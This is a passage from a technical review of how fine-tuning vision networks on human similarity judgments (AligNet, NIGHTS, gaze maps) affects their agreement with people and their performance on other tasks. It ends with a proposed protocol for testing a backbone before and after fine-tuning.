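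Drawing all three images at random would rarely produce a close pair. If the clusters were equal in size, only about 0.6% of random triplets would contain two images from the same cluster. The others would mostly contain three unrelated images, as in THINGS. Students trained on random triplets did consistently worse at learning from one example. Pairs from the same cluster worked as well as pairs from the same ImageNet class, so the method doesn't need class labels.

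The teacher's label for a triplet is the set of softmax probabilities for its three pairs. For a gecko, a frog and a fern, these might be 0.85 for gecko and frog, 0.10 for gecko and fern, and 0.05 for frog and fern. A single odd-one-out choice would only train the student to group the two animals. The probabilities also show that the gecko is slightly closer to the fern than the frog is.

The final dataset has ten million triplets, so each ImageNet photograph appears in about 23 of them on average. The 1.28 million images allow about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ triplets, but using more than ten million brought no further improvement on other tasks.

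### Training the students

Fine-tuning then changes all of a student's weights to minimize

```
L_match + λ‖θ − θ*‖²      with      L_match = average over triplets of  Σ p log(p / q)
```

Here *p* stands for the teacher's three probabilities and *q* for the student's. θ contains the student's weights, and θ* contains their values before fine-tuning. L_match is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence with the same form as the loss for the teacher's readout.

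The student computes its probabilities by dividing its dot products by a temperature of 100 and applying a softmax. If the dot products of the three pairs are 300, 200 and 100, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the first pair would get practically all of the probability. The division therefore lets the student match a moderate label without first shrinking all its feature vectors. The teacher uses a temperature of 1 because fitting its readout has already scaled its dot products to produce realistic probabilities.

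The second term, called weight decay to initialization, pulls the weights back towards their starting values. Ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero, which would gradually erase what the network had learned. The penalty on a restricted readout similarly pulls *W* towards a scaled identity instead of zero.

The penalty protects the original features less here than in a readout. In a readout, if *W* is close to *mI*, every transformed vector is close to *m* times the original. In a deep network, small changes to the weights can still produce quite different features. For example, suppose a network has two weights and multiplies its input by 0.1 and then by 10, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. Adding 0.1 to the first weight doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the second raises it by only 1%, yet both changes incur the same penalty. The team's ablations, which change one part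 of the pipeline at a time, vary the teacher, the triplets and the size of the student, but not this penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributes.

All the students are vision transformers, mostly of the same size, so they differ mainly in their original training. ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L are classifiers of increasing size that learned from ImageNet labels. DINOv1 and DINOv2 learned from images without labels, DINOv1 from ImageNet and DINOv2 from a larger collection. CapPa learned to write captions for images in JFT-3B, a private Google dataset. SigLIP ViT-B is a smaller model from the teacher's family. All of these networks date from 2023 or earlier.

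### The Levels judgments

THINGS is a poor test of fine distinctions, so Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a second set of odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, using photographs from ImageNet. They recruited 508 people online and kept the data of 473, excluding the others mostly for failing attention checks or running out of time too often. Each person judged 330 triplets, and five people judged each of the almost 30,000 different triplets.

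The triplets come at three levels of abstraction. A coarse-grained triplet shows three different categories, such as a dog, a teapot and a lorry. A fine-grained triplet shows three photographs from the same category, so people must judge by details such as pose or setting. A class-boundary triplet has two photographs from one category and one from another. Because ImageNet has many dog breeds and bird species, the team first merged its 1,000 classes into 717 broader categories and sampled from those.

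People answered class-boundary triplets fastest, with a median of 2.0 seconds, compared with 3.1 seconds for fine-grained and 3.3 for coarse-grained ones. They also agreed most on the class-boundary triplets. Each person's answer matched the majority answer of the other people who saw the same triplet 89.21% of the time for class-boundary triplets, 65.92% for fine-grained and 61.92% for coarse-grained.

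The paper uses these figures as noise ceilings, but a model can score above them because it is scored against the majority answer. Suppose four out of five people pick the same image. Each of the four agrees with the majority of the others and the fifth does not, so human agreement is 80%. A model that picks the popular image scores 100%. The AligNet students score 66% to 69% on coarse-grained triplets, above the human figure of 61.92%, but they may still be far from perfect. The true limit is higher, though probably below 100%, because the majority among five people depends partly on which five took part.

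### Four versions of each student

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested each student in four versions. "Original" is the pretrained network. "Distillation" is the network fine-tuned with an unaligned teacher, SigLIP-So400m without its readout, so it uses no human judgments. "Frozen readout" keeps the student's weights fixed and fits a linear readout to the THINGS judgments, as for the teacher. "AligNet" is the full method. The table gives odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS in percent.

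| Student | Original | Distillation | Frozen readout | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 39.28 | 49.97 | 50.01 | 59.44 |
| ViT-B | 34.92 | 47.47 | 45.47 | 60.45 |
| ViT-L | 34.84 | 49.30 | 44.40 | 60.75 |
| DINOv1 | 46.75 | 47.91 | 56.80 | 60.56 |
| DINOv2 | 51.24 | 49.49 | 60.51 | 62.13 |
| CapPa | 40.58 | 46.97 | 61.04 | 62.11 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.20 | 46.44 | 61.53 | 62.54 |

AligNet scores highest for every student, but its lead over the frozen readout ranges from 1 point for SigLIP ViT-B to 16 points for ViT-L. It also narrows the gap between the highest and lowest student scores from 16 points to 3. Three students score slightly higher than the teacher that produced their labels.

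The results also hold for other judgments. On King and colleagues' picture arrangements, ViT-B's correlation with people is 0.046 originally, 0.204 with a frozen readout and 0.660 with AligNet. For SigLIP ViT-B, the corresponding values are 0.332, 0.595 and 0.659. The paper reports increases of up to 14-fold on such data, but that figure is so large mostly because ViT-B's original correlation was close to zero. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares nine AligNet networks with their originals and finds that agreement with people's triplet choices rises from 48.0% to 57.9%.

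The uncertainty of AligNet students also better matches how hard people find each triplet, as measured by response time. The team measured a network's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities, which is highest when all three are equal. On coarse-grained triplets, the rank correlation between this entropy and people's response times was at most 0.18 for the original networks and about 0.5 for the AligNet students.

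### Why a readout is enough for some backbones

For DINOv2, CapPa and SigLIP ViT-B, which were all trained on very large image collections, the frozen readout achieves 85% to 95% of AligNet's improvement on THINGS. For the three supervised ViTs, it achieves only 37% to 53%.

One explanation is that the supervised ViTs' features lack what the readout needs. Classifier training doesn't reward features that beagles share with salmon, so the network may never develop them, or may lose them before the last layer. DINOv1 has the same architecture as ViT-B and was trained on the same photographs, but without the labels. With a frozen readout it scores 56.80%, 11 points more than ViT-B and 5 fewer than SigLIP ViT-B. The objective therefore seems to matter more than the choice of photographs, though this comparison covers only single networks.

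The results by model size suggest the same conclusion. Among the supervised ViTs, the readout works best on the smallest and worst on the largest, which would make sense if a larger network fits the class labels more closely and keeps less other information. But not every ImageNet classifier fits this pattern. AlexNet, which is much older, did better with a linear map in the 2022 comparison.

Alternatively, the features may contain enough information, but 1,854 photographs are too few to learn how to use it. If a classifier puts each class in an arbitrary place, a linear map may still be able to bring the animals together, but it has to learn separately where to put each class, such as beagles or salmon. THINGS has one photograph of each object, while the AligNet triplets draw on about 1,300 photographs of each ImageNet class.

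The results of Born and colleagues help separate the two explanations. They fitted their readouts to about a million trials with pictures from ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 photographs covering all the classes. With a fixed linear map, the original ViT still fell far behind its AligNet version, while SigLIP did not. Since a much wider range of photographs didn't close the ViT's gap, the information may be missing from its last layer or present only in a form that no linear map can use. A nonlinear head might recover some of it, as the MLP did for CLIP on the dog photographs.

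Fine-tuning can teach a network new distinctions as well as make use of ones already present in its earlier layers. The AligNet team trained a ViT-B on the AligNet triplets from random weights, and it predicted THINGS choices almost as well as the pretrained students. The triplets are evidently enough to teach this structure without pretraining, so ViT-B's 60.45% is weak evidence about what its layers contained before fine-tuning.

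Pretraining still matters for other tasks. With one labelled example per class, the network trained from random weights classified about 27% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 56% for SigLIP ViT-B.

### Where the readout loses agreement with people

Fitting a readout improved every student on THINGS but made several worse on Levels. The table shows the accuracy of four students, in percent.

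| Student | Level | Original | Distillation | Frozen readout | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Coarse-grained | 40.08 | 58.82 | 46.29 | 67.09 |
| ViT-S | Fine-grained | 51.30 | 58.80 | 43.41 | 58.93 |
| ViT-S | Class-boundary | 92.23 | 92.64 | 85.31 | 93.80 |
| DINOv1 | Coarse-grained | 52.44 | 55.86 | 57.82 | 65.70 |
| DINOv1 | Fine-grained | 62.92 | 59.76 | 60.91 | 62.92 |
| DINOv1 | Class-boundary | 90.09 | 92.39 | 88.84 | 94.03 |
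| DINOv2 | Coarse-grained | 57.38 | 49.37 | 66.09 | 68.56 |
| DINOv2 | Fine-grained | 57.72 | 55.31 | 55.72 | 62.24 |
| DINOv2 | Class-boundary | 89.74 | 88.46 | 90.13 | 93.45 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | Coarse-grained | 46.88 | 51.72 | 68.17 | 68.47 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | Fine-grained | 53.44 | 57.39 | 57.71 | 60.94 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | Class-boundary | 81.96 | 90.81 | 91.32 | 93.75 |

The readout raised coarse-grained accuracy for all seven students, but lowered fine-grained accuracy for five of them and class-boundary accuracy for three. ViT-S lost the most, dropping 8 points on fine-grained triplets and 7 on class-boundary ones. These drops occurred even though the readout's penalty pulls it towards the original features.

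As with the naive transform, the fit can shrink fine distinctions that don't affect the THINGS choices. The loss is largest for ViT-S, whose features suit the THINGS choices poorly. A readout probably has to distort such features more to fit the choices, though the paper doesn't measure this.

AligNet raised accuracy for every student at every level, except for DINOv1's fine-grained accuracy, which stayed at 62.92%. The researchers found the fine-grained gains surprising because neither the teacher nor the students had learned from fine-grained human judgments. They hypothesize that the students combine the broad structure from people with the teacher's own information about which images are similar.

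The distillation results for the supervised ViTs support the part of this hypothesis about the teacher. Distillation alone raised ViT-S's accuracy on fine-grained triplets by 7.5 points, and aligning the teacher added only 0.1. ViT-B rose from 46.04% to 57.04% with distillation and to 60.02% with AligNet. These networks seem to have learned most of their fine distinctions from SigLIP. For DINOv1 and DINOv2, however, distillation alone lowered fine-grained accuracy, and only the aligned teacher brought it back to the original level or above.

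Levels and the AligNet triplets both use photographs from ImageNet, so Levels tests new judgments but not unfamiliar kinds of picture. The ratings by Peterson and colleagues avoid this problem. On their five sets of closely related pictures, such as fruits or furniture, the readout lowered DINOv1's average correlation with the human ratings from 0.474 to 0.426, while AligNet left it almost unchanged at 0.475. For DINOv2, the readout lowered the correlation from 0.462 to 0.452, and AligNet raised it to 0.524.

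The team also gave the Levels triplets to two general-purpose models that answer in words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, scored 61.3% on coarse-grained, 61.3% on fine-grained and 89.9% on class-boundary triplets. The paper describes both models as substantially worse than the AligNet students, which is fair for the coarse-grained triplets, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than five of the seven students on the fine-grained ones.

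### One example, new subtypes and misleading photographs

After fine-tuning, the team froze the students and trained linear classifiers on their features. In the one-shot test, where each classifier was trained on one labelled photograph per class, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 combinations of four students and ten datasets. The datasets ranged from bird species to types of scene. The largest gain was for DINOv2 on cat and dog breeds, where accuracy rose 2.7-fold.

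BREEDS, the group of four benchmarks that includes Entity-13, tests whether a classifier recognizes unseen subtypes. Every student improved on all four, and those with the lowest original scores improved the most. The teacher's network also improved when the team fine-tuned it as a student on the labels it had helped produce.

ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong and people usually get right. AligNet fine-tuning raised accuracy for every student in the main comparison, by up to 9.5 percentage points, but ViT-B still reached only 15.2% and SigLIP ViT-B 37%.

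The gLocal transform helped CLIP but usually made ImageNet-trained networks worse at recognizing fine classes, whereas supervised networks are among those that benefit most from AligNet. With ten labelled examples per class, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points for ViT-S, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L. The two methods may differ because supervised networks lack useful features, which fine-tuning lets them learn from the teacher. Stronger networks have less to gain. For example, SigLIP 2, released in February 2025, starts from higher scores than SigLIP and improves less.

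Most of the one-shot gain comes from copying a strong network with well-chosen triplets, and doesn't depend on human judgments. Students with an unaligned teacher improved on the original networks almost as much as students with an aligned one. Aligning the teacher still helped slightly. AligNet did better in 80 of 110 combinations of student and dataset, and the effect was statistically significant.

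### Separating the judgments from the teacher

The same problem affects the comparison between AligNet and the frozen readout. The readout learns from 1,854 photographs and uses only the student's own features. AligNet's students train on more than a million photographs, in triplets that always include a close pair, with labels from a network several times the size of a ViT-B. Any of these differences could improve a student, whether or not its backbone needed to change.

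The distillation control addresses part of this objection because it uses the same source of photographs and the same large network, and leaves out only the readout fitted to human judgments. On THINGS, ViT-B gained 12.6 points from distillation and another 13.0 when the teacher was human-aligned. SigLIP ViT-B gained 3.2 points and then another 16.1. DINOv2 lost 1.8 points from distillation and then gained 12.6. Aligning the teacher added between 9 and 16 points for all seven students, so more images and a larger teacher can't explain the whole improvement.

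The unaligned teacher may be a slightly weak control. Without the readout, its dot products aren't scaled to match people's choices, so its probabilities could be much too confident or not confident enough. A better-scaled unaligned teacher might have produced better students. Each condition also used clusters from its own teacher, so the two conditions differ in their triplets as well as their labels.

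An experiment with new participants gives more direct evidence that the readout passes on information about human similarity judgments. The team compared the AligNet and distillation versions of ViT-B and selected pairs of photographs from the same ImageNet class whose similarities differed most between the two networks. AligNet placed 100 of these pairs much closer together than the distilled network did, and the distilled network placed another 100 much closer together than AligNet did. Forty-nine people then rated how similar the content of each pair was. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and −0.12 with those of the distilled network. All 49 gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet had placed closer together.

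Two features of the design made a clear result more likely. The pairs were extreme cases, and participants were told to ignore superficial visual features. The distilled network seems to separate photographs partly by colour and style, so participants were told to ignore some of the differences it was sensitive to. The experiment shows that AligNet matches people's sense of what a picture is about, which is narrower than similarity in general.

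None of these controls shows whether the backbone had to change, because distillation and AligNet both train all of the student's weights. For DINOv2, CapPa and SigLIP ViT-B, the question matters little on broad judgments, because AligNet beat the readout by less than 2 points on THINGS. With CapPa, the readout was slightly ahead on the coarse-grained Levels triplets, at 66.73% against 66.06%.

For the supervised ViTs, the question is open. One could test this by freezing ViT-B and fitting its readout to the ten million AligNet triplets instead of the THINGS judgments. If its accuracy on THINGS stayed near 45%, the frozen features would be limiting it. If it rose towards 60%, the additional photographs and labels would explain most of AligNet's lead. The results of Born and colleagues make the first outcome more likely, but they are based on different judgments and labels.

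Fitting a THINGS readout to the distilled ViT-B would be just as informative. SigLIP's features need only a linear map to predict people's similarity judgments well. If ViT-B had acquired similar features through distillation, a linear map should be enough for it too, and training the backbone would not have required human judgments.

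## What fine-tuning does to the rest of the representation

Fine-tuning on human judgments changes features that other tasks also use. CLIP lost five points of zero-shot accuracy when Ghiasvand and colleagues fine-tuned it without an anchor on similarity scores for dogs, but AligNet's student models improved on most of the tasks researchers tested. Whether a backbone gets worse depends on how training starts, which judgments it uses, and which tasks researchers test afterwards.

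### How training everything at once distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain one way the damage can arise. They analyse a network with two layers and no nonlinearity. The backbone is a matrix *B* that turns an input *x* into features *Bx*, and the head *v* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Training reduces the squared error in small steps, and each step changes the backbone as follows:

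```
f(x) = v · (B x)
change in B  ∝  v Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) x_iᵀ
```

Here *y_i* is the right answer for the training input *x_i*. Every term in the sum contains a training input. If a direction *u* is orthogonal to all the training inputs, then *x_iᵀu* is zero for every *i*, so *Bu*, the backbone's response to *u*, never changes. Training therefore changes the features only in directions that the training data cover.

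This becomes a problem because one head has to work for both. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, the backbone's only feature is 3 times their sum, and the right answer is 20 times their sum. Every training input is (1, 0), and the head's weight starts at 0. If only the head is trained, its weight rises to 6.67, and the network also gives the right answer, 20, for the new input (0, 1).

If the head and backbone train together, the backbone's first weight grows while the head is still far from 6.67. With very small steps, the head ends at 4 and the backbone's weights at 5 and 3. The network then gives the correct answer for (1, 0), 4 × 5 = 20, but its answer for (0, 1) is 4 × 3 = 12. (The square of the first backbone weight minus the square of the head stays at 9 throughout training, from 9 − 0 at the start to 25 − 16 at the end.) Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the head never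 rises above 4. Starting the head at 6.67 does help, because the network then makes no errors on the training inputs, so no weights change.

For the general case, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower limit on the fine-tuned network's error on data that vary in every direction:

```
√error  ≥  √σ · ( (c / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)²  −  ε )
```

- φ measures how far the starting head is from the right one.
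- ε is the error in the pretrained features.
- *c*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the features rely on directions that the training inputs don't cover.
- *k* is the number of features, *w* contains the weights of the true function, and σ is the smallest amount by which the new data vary in any direction.

The limit holds at every moment of training. If the pretrained features are perfect, ε is zero and fine-tuning from a random head always leaves some error, while training only the head leaves none. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on data like the training data because it can adjust *B* to fit that data. When the head starts out right, φ is zero and the limit does not constrain the error.

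### The 2022 experiments and head-first training

The remedy that follows from φ is to train the head on the frozen backbone first, then fine-tune the whole network. Kumar and colleagues compared this with the two simpler methods on image classification, using networks from 2022 or earlier. They trained on six datasets and tested on new images of the same kind, then on ten sets of images that differed from the training data. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

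| Method | Same kind of images | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training only the head beat fine-tuning the whole network on eight of the ten test sets whose images differed from the training data. The gap was widest for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where training only the head scored 79.7% and fine-tuning scored 55.5%. The two exceptions were test sets built to resemble the training data closely. Fine-tuning also did better when the backbone's original features were poorer, as the theory suggests.

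Head-first training had the best average on both kinds of images. On one of the ten sets, Entity-30, it scored below the head alone (62.3% against 63.2%), but the difference is within the margin of error.

To rule out ordinary overfitting, the team chose each method's learning rate and stopping point using the different images themselves. Fine-tuning the whole network still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the head.

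They also measured how far the features moved, on a dataset where a network might learn "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and then have to recognize polar bears. Fine-tuning everything at once moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of the new kinds by 0.0167. Head-first training moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009. The large reduction is good evidence that the head's starting point matters. The features of new images moved less, as the theory predicts, but only 11% less when everything was fine-tuned at once, which is far from the simple picture in which some features move and others stay put. Polar bears probably share most of their visual properties with other bears, and in a deep network a change to one layer affects nearly every image.

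### What carries over to similarity judgments

Most similarity losses compare the features directly, by cosine or dot product, without adding a new head, so there are no random weights to distort the backbone's first updates. The initial errors come from real differences between the network's similarities and human judgments, and a backbone that already matched those judgments would hardly change.

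The argument about directions still applies. For a linear backbone, the similarity of two images is (*Bx_i*) · (*Bx_j*), and its gradient again contains only training inputs. Suppose the training images vary in shape but not in texture, and the fit doubles the backbone's response to shape. Two new images with the same shape and opposite textures, (1, 1) and (1, −1), have a cosine of 0 before training. Afterward, their features are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine is 0.6. The response to texture has not changed, but texture now counts for less in every comparison. The naive readout can harm a few-shot classifier in much the same way, but fine-tuning makes the change inside the backbone.

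Head-first training has no direct equivalent when there is no head, but one could first fit a linear readout to the judgments and then fine-tune the readout and backbone together. The backbone would then only have to correct the errors that the readout couldn't. Kumar and colleagues tested only classification, and their theory assumes a separate head, so their work doesn't show whether this would protect the other features.

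Networks that predict ratings do need a new head. This may partly explain why full fine-tuning was unreliable when Yadav and colleagues predicted image quality. It can't be the whole explanation, because changing the head's activation function made training stable.

### Unfreezing the backbone in gaze estimation

*PaGE* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used another kind of human perceptual data. It trained a network to find what a person in a picture is looking at, using about 200,000 labelled examples from three datasets. A new decoder turned features from the backbone, DINOv3 (a successor to DINOv2), into a map of likely gaze targets. The table gives the average distance between predicted and marked targets for the ViT-B version, with images scaled to 1 by 1. Lower is better.

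| Training | GazeFollow | VideoAttentionTarget | ChildPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder only | 0.0939 | 0.0886 | 0.0883 |
| Everything from the start | 0.1881 | 0.1733 | 0.1632 |
| Decoder first, then everything | 0.0892 | 0.0844 | 0.0810 |

Unfreezing the backbone from the start roughly doubled the error. Unfreezing it after the decoder had learned its task reduced the error by 5% to 8%. Ye and colleagues suggest that an untrained decoder can't yet use the backbone's features, so it sends back noisy gradients that prevent the backbone from learning anything useful.

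The result supports training the decoder first, but the feature-distortion argument doesn't fully explain it. Under that argument, a model fine-tuned all at once should still do well on data like its training data and fail on other data, but here it failed on new images from the same datasets. The learning rate may be responsible. Ye and colleagues trained the decoder at a rate of 0.001 but fine-tuned the whole model at 0.00001, because they had found that fine-tuning tended to overfit and become unstable. If the run that trained everything from the start used the decoder's rate, the backbone was trained at 100 times the rate they chose for fine-tuning, which alone could have ruined its features.

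Ye and colleagues measured only gaze estimation, so their comparison doesn't show what either procedure did to the backbone's usefulness for anything else.

### Backbones tuned on similarity judgments

In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test of how fine-tuning on similarity judgments affects other tasks. They fine-tuned several vision transformers on 13,900 triplets from NIGHTS, the synthetic-image dataset used to train DreamSim, then froze them and compared them with the original models. The images in a NIGHTS triplet show roughly the same thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or number of objects, and the dataset includes only triplets on which all the raters agreed.

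Each triplet has a reference image and two variations. The loss is zero once the variation that people chose is closer to the reference than the other one by at least 0.05 in cosine distance, so triplets that the network gets right by that margin no longer change it. Training used rank-16 LoRA without a new head, and the loss had no term to keep the features near their original values.

Besides DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP, the backbones included OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and SynCLR, which learned from computer-generated images. The "ensemble" joins the features of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP. The table shows three measures before and after fine-tuning:

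- Retrieval is the percentage of customers' photographs for which the closest of 21,438 shop photographs shows the same piece of clothing.
- Counting error is the average error in the number of objects in simple computer-generated scenes, judged from the most similar training images.
- Classification is the average accuracy of a linear classifier on seven datasets of natural images, in percent.

| Backbone | Retrieval | Counting error | Classification |
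|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 8.02 → 11.69 | 1.25 → 1.08 | 84.6 → 82.0 |
| DINOv2 | 5.95 → 9.03 | 1.18 → 0.84 | 86.6 → 84.6 |
| CLIP | 4.59 → 8.62 | 1.09 → 0.81 | 82.5 → 82.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 14.88 → 16.85 | 0.97 → 0.80 | 86.3 → 82.0 |
| SynCLR | 4.88 → 8.35 | 1.05 → 0.98 | 82.8 → 82.2 |
| Ensemble | 13.54 → 23.39 | 1.10 → 0.83 | 89.4 → 88.1 |

For every backbone, fine-tuning improved retrieval and counting but worsened classification. The fine-tuned version counted more accurately in 35 of 36 comparisons across three datasets and two error measures. On the two datasets of real photographs, which can show tens or hundreds of objects, the average errors were still between 41 and 54 after fine-tuning, so the features remained poor for counting. The team suspects that the network learned about number because many NIGHTS triplets vary in the number of objects.

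Classification accuracy changed more on individual datasets than the averages suggest. The fine-tuned backbones did worse in 35 of the 42 combinations of backbone and dataset, and five of the seven improvements were on the same dataset. SynCLR lost up to 5.7 points on six of the seven datasets, but its average dropped by only 0.6 points because its accuracy on the remaining dataset rose from 56.2% to 70.9%. Sundaram and colleagues attribute the losses to the human judgments rather than the synthetic pictures, because SynCLR had already been trained on synthetic pictures before fine-tuning.

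Accuracy on medical and satellite images mostly changed little. Results on tests of structure and layout were mixed, though scores on some tests of an object's position or orientation improved for all six backbones.

This last group also includes the counting scenes, where the result is reversed. Fine-tuning had reduced the counting error based on similar images, but it made five of the six backbones worse when a linear classifier had to name the exact number of objects. SynCLR's accuracy dropped from 90.9% to 81.7%. One explanation is that number now has more influence on which images are close together, but a linear classifier can extract it less precisely. Classification accuracy also treats an answer of five instead of six as completely wrong, whereas the counting error is smaller the closer the answer is. Sundaram and colleagues regard classification as a poor test of counting for this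 reason.

### Segmentation and depth

Segmentation assigns each part of an image to an object or category, and depth estimation predicts how far away each part is. Both need features for separate image patches, but the NIGHTS judgments apply to whole images. The team therefore fine-tuned separate versions of DINO and DINOv2 with a loss that compared images using both their overall vectors and the averages of their patch vectors. They then trained a single linear layer on the frozen patch features.

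DINO improved on all ten segmentation scores (two measures on each of five datasets) and on 17 of 18 depth scores. The paper's text claims all 18, but one measure of relative error rose from 3.517 to 3.759. DINOv2 improved on only six of the ten segmentation scores and ten of the 18 depth scores. Its overlap with the correct regions on Pascal VOC, a standard segmentation benchmark, fell from 0.686 to 0.635.

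In all four cases where fine-tuning made DINOv2 worse at segmentation, the dataset was one its makers had used to select its original training images. Fine-tuning on other data may have moved the features away from images they already suited, which would hurt a backbone most on the tasks it was best prepared for. However, DINOv2 improved on every measure for one depth dataset that had also contributed to its original training, so this doesn't explain all the results.

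Sundaram and colleagues also used the backbones to choose examples for OpenFlamingo, a model that answers in text after seeing a few labelled images. OpenFlamingo classified new images more accurately when the fine-tuned backbones selected its three examples, and so did IDEFICS2, a second such model. Accuracy improved even on eye scans and scenes from a computer game.

Some of these benefits are possible without changing the backbone. For two convolutional networks, the team trained an MLP head on the frozen features instead of using LoRA. With ConvNeXt, the root-mean-square counting error fell from 2.05 to 1.63 and retrieval rose from 2.12% to 2.81%. Freezing the backbone also keeps the original features available for classification, but the team didn't compare the head and LoRA on the same backbone.

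### The choice of judgments

Sundaram and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with 13,900 triplets from each of three other sources to test whether any extra training would have helped. The BAPPS triplets contained distorted image patches, and the THINGS triplets contained different kinds of object. The third set needed no similarity judgments because each triplet combined two ImageNet pictures from one class with one from another.

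Fine-tuning on NIGHTS improved counting, retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation the most. Fine-tuning on BAPPS or the ImageNet triplets made little difference to counting and retrieval, and fine-tuning on THINGS made both worse. The original DINO classified best on almost every dataset tested, and BAPPS and the ImageNet triplets often reduced classification performance less than NIGHTS did.

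The team's explanation is that many vision tasks depend on the properties NIGHTS covers, such as pose, style and number, which lie between low-level distortions and abstract categories. This would also explain the losses in classification, since two dogs in the same pose may belong to different breeds.

THINGS may also have done so badly because people disagree about many of its triplets, while NIGHTS contains only unanimous choices. A loss that pushes the network to satisfy every answer by a fixed margin will also train it on those contested answers. The ImageNet triplets aren't a full control either, because they change the pictures as well as the labels. To isolate the effect of the judgments, one would keep the NIGHTS pictures and take the labels from an unaligned network, as the AligNet team did with its distilled students.

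The amount of training also mattered. During fine-tuning on NIGHTS, clothing retrieval performance rose quickly and began to decline after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above the original model's. At 16 triplets per step, that is little more than one pass through the data. The team trained the main models for up to eight passes and kept the version that best fitted held-out judgments, which may not be the best version for other tasks.

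Fine-tuning on human judgments can improve classification, as it did in AligNet, though AligNet used a strong teacher, far more images and labels that reflect broad categories. The type of judgment may also affect how interpretable the features are. Among the vision models compared in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, those that agreed more with people's coarse similarity judgments also had features that people found easier to interpret.

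Fine-tuning on one type of similarity judgment can also leave agreement with another type almost unchanged. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested their AligNet students on BAPPS, using features from the first five layers, and agreement with people changed only slightly, usually for the better. This suggests that fine-tuning did not harm low-level perception, but the AligNet loss acts on the output, so the early layers were the least likely to show damage.

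### Protecting accuracy during fine-tuning

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, reports human-like changes with no drop in classification performance. He fine-tuned a ViT-B on maps of where people look in 10,000 photographs, training only the attention weights, which are about a third of the total. One term of the loss pulled the network's attention towards the human maps, and another kept the vector that the classifier reads close to its original value.

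The network's attention became more like people's, and its accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. By one calculation, the results were 222 times as probable if accuracy was unchanged as if it had changed. The evidence for unchanged accuracy was similarly strong on images with added noise or blur, and on ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual places.

Knights' results don't show that fine-tuning left all of the network's other abilities intact. Classification was the ability least likely to get worse, because the classifier stayed frozen and the loss protected the vector it takes as input. Knights didn't test segmentation or depth estimation, which depend on patch features that the loss didn't protect. The benefit was also small. On his measure of the preference for looking at living things over other objects, people scored 0.077, while fine-tuning raised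 the network's score from 0.021 to 0.029.

The same kind of fine-tuning failed on a ResNet-50, where ImageNet accuracy dropped from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights attributes this to the lack of separate attention weights in convolutional networks. But agreement with the human maps also dropped, from 0.39 to 0.11, so the result is poor evidence of a trade-off between human-like attention and accuracy.

His control is useful for similarity judgments too. He trained another copy of the ViT on the same maps but paired each map with the wrong photograph. This copy's attention also moved slightly towards people's, so some of the effect came from the general form of the maps, such as how concentrated they are. Only the difference between the two copies reflects where people looked in each particular photograph.

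### A before-and-after test

These results suggest a short protocol for anyone who fine-tunes a backbone on human judgments. Save the original weights, freeze both versions, and run the same tasks on each:

| Task | How to run it | What a drop can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Other human judgments | New images, at a different level of detail from the training judgments | The network has traded one kind of similarity for another |
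| Broad and fine classification | Linear classifier, with five labels per class and with all labels | Distinctions that have shrunk or disappeared |
| Retrieval and counting | Nearest neighbours, with no further training | Changes in what makes images close |
| Segmentation and depth | Linear layer on the patch features | Loss of spatial detail |
| Unfamiliar images | Classifiers trained on photographs, tested on sketches or paintings | Distortion outside the training data |
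| Zero-shot labelling | For CLIP-like models, with the text encoder they will use | A broken match between images and words |

Researchers should set the margin for damage before looking at the results. A reasonable rule is to count a drop on any single task if it exceeds one percentage point (or an equivalent margin for error measures) and is larger than the variation between at least three fine-tuning runs. Each task should be judged separately, because a gain on one can hide losses on several others, as it did for SynCLR. Test sets must be large enough to detect such a drop. At 80% accuracy on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.3 points, so "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that fine-tuning did no damage. Comparing the original and fine-tuned networks image by image makes the test more sensitive.

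Neighbour retention and CKA measure how much the features have moved, which isn't necessarily damage. If only the classifier trained on five labels per class gets worse, the information is probably still there but harder to learn from a few examples. If the classifier trained on all the labels also gets worse, the next step is to fit a linear map that predicts the original features from the new ones and test it on held-out images. A linear readout can no longer recover whatever the map can't predict, although a nonlinear one might.

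If a network does worse on another task after fine-tuning, repeating the fine-tuning with the same images but shuffled judgments can help identify the cause. If performance on that task drops by as much, the training procedure caused the drop, not the content of the judgments. Testing several checkpoints from the same run will show whether the drop was there from the start or appeared only after agreement with people had stopped improving. The tasks used to choose between checkpoints should be kept out of the final test, because otherwise the final scores will be too favourable.

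## Checking whether a good fit shows a shared representation

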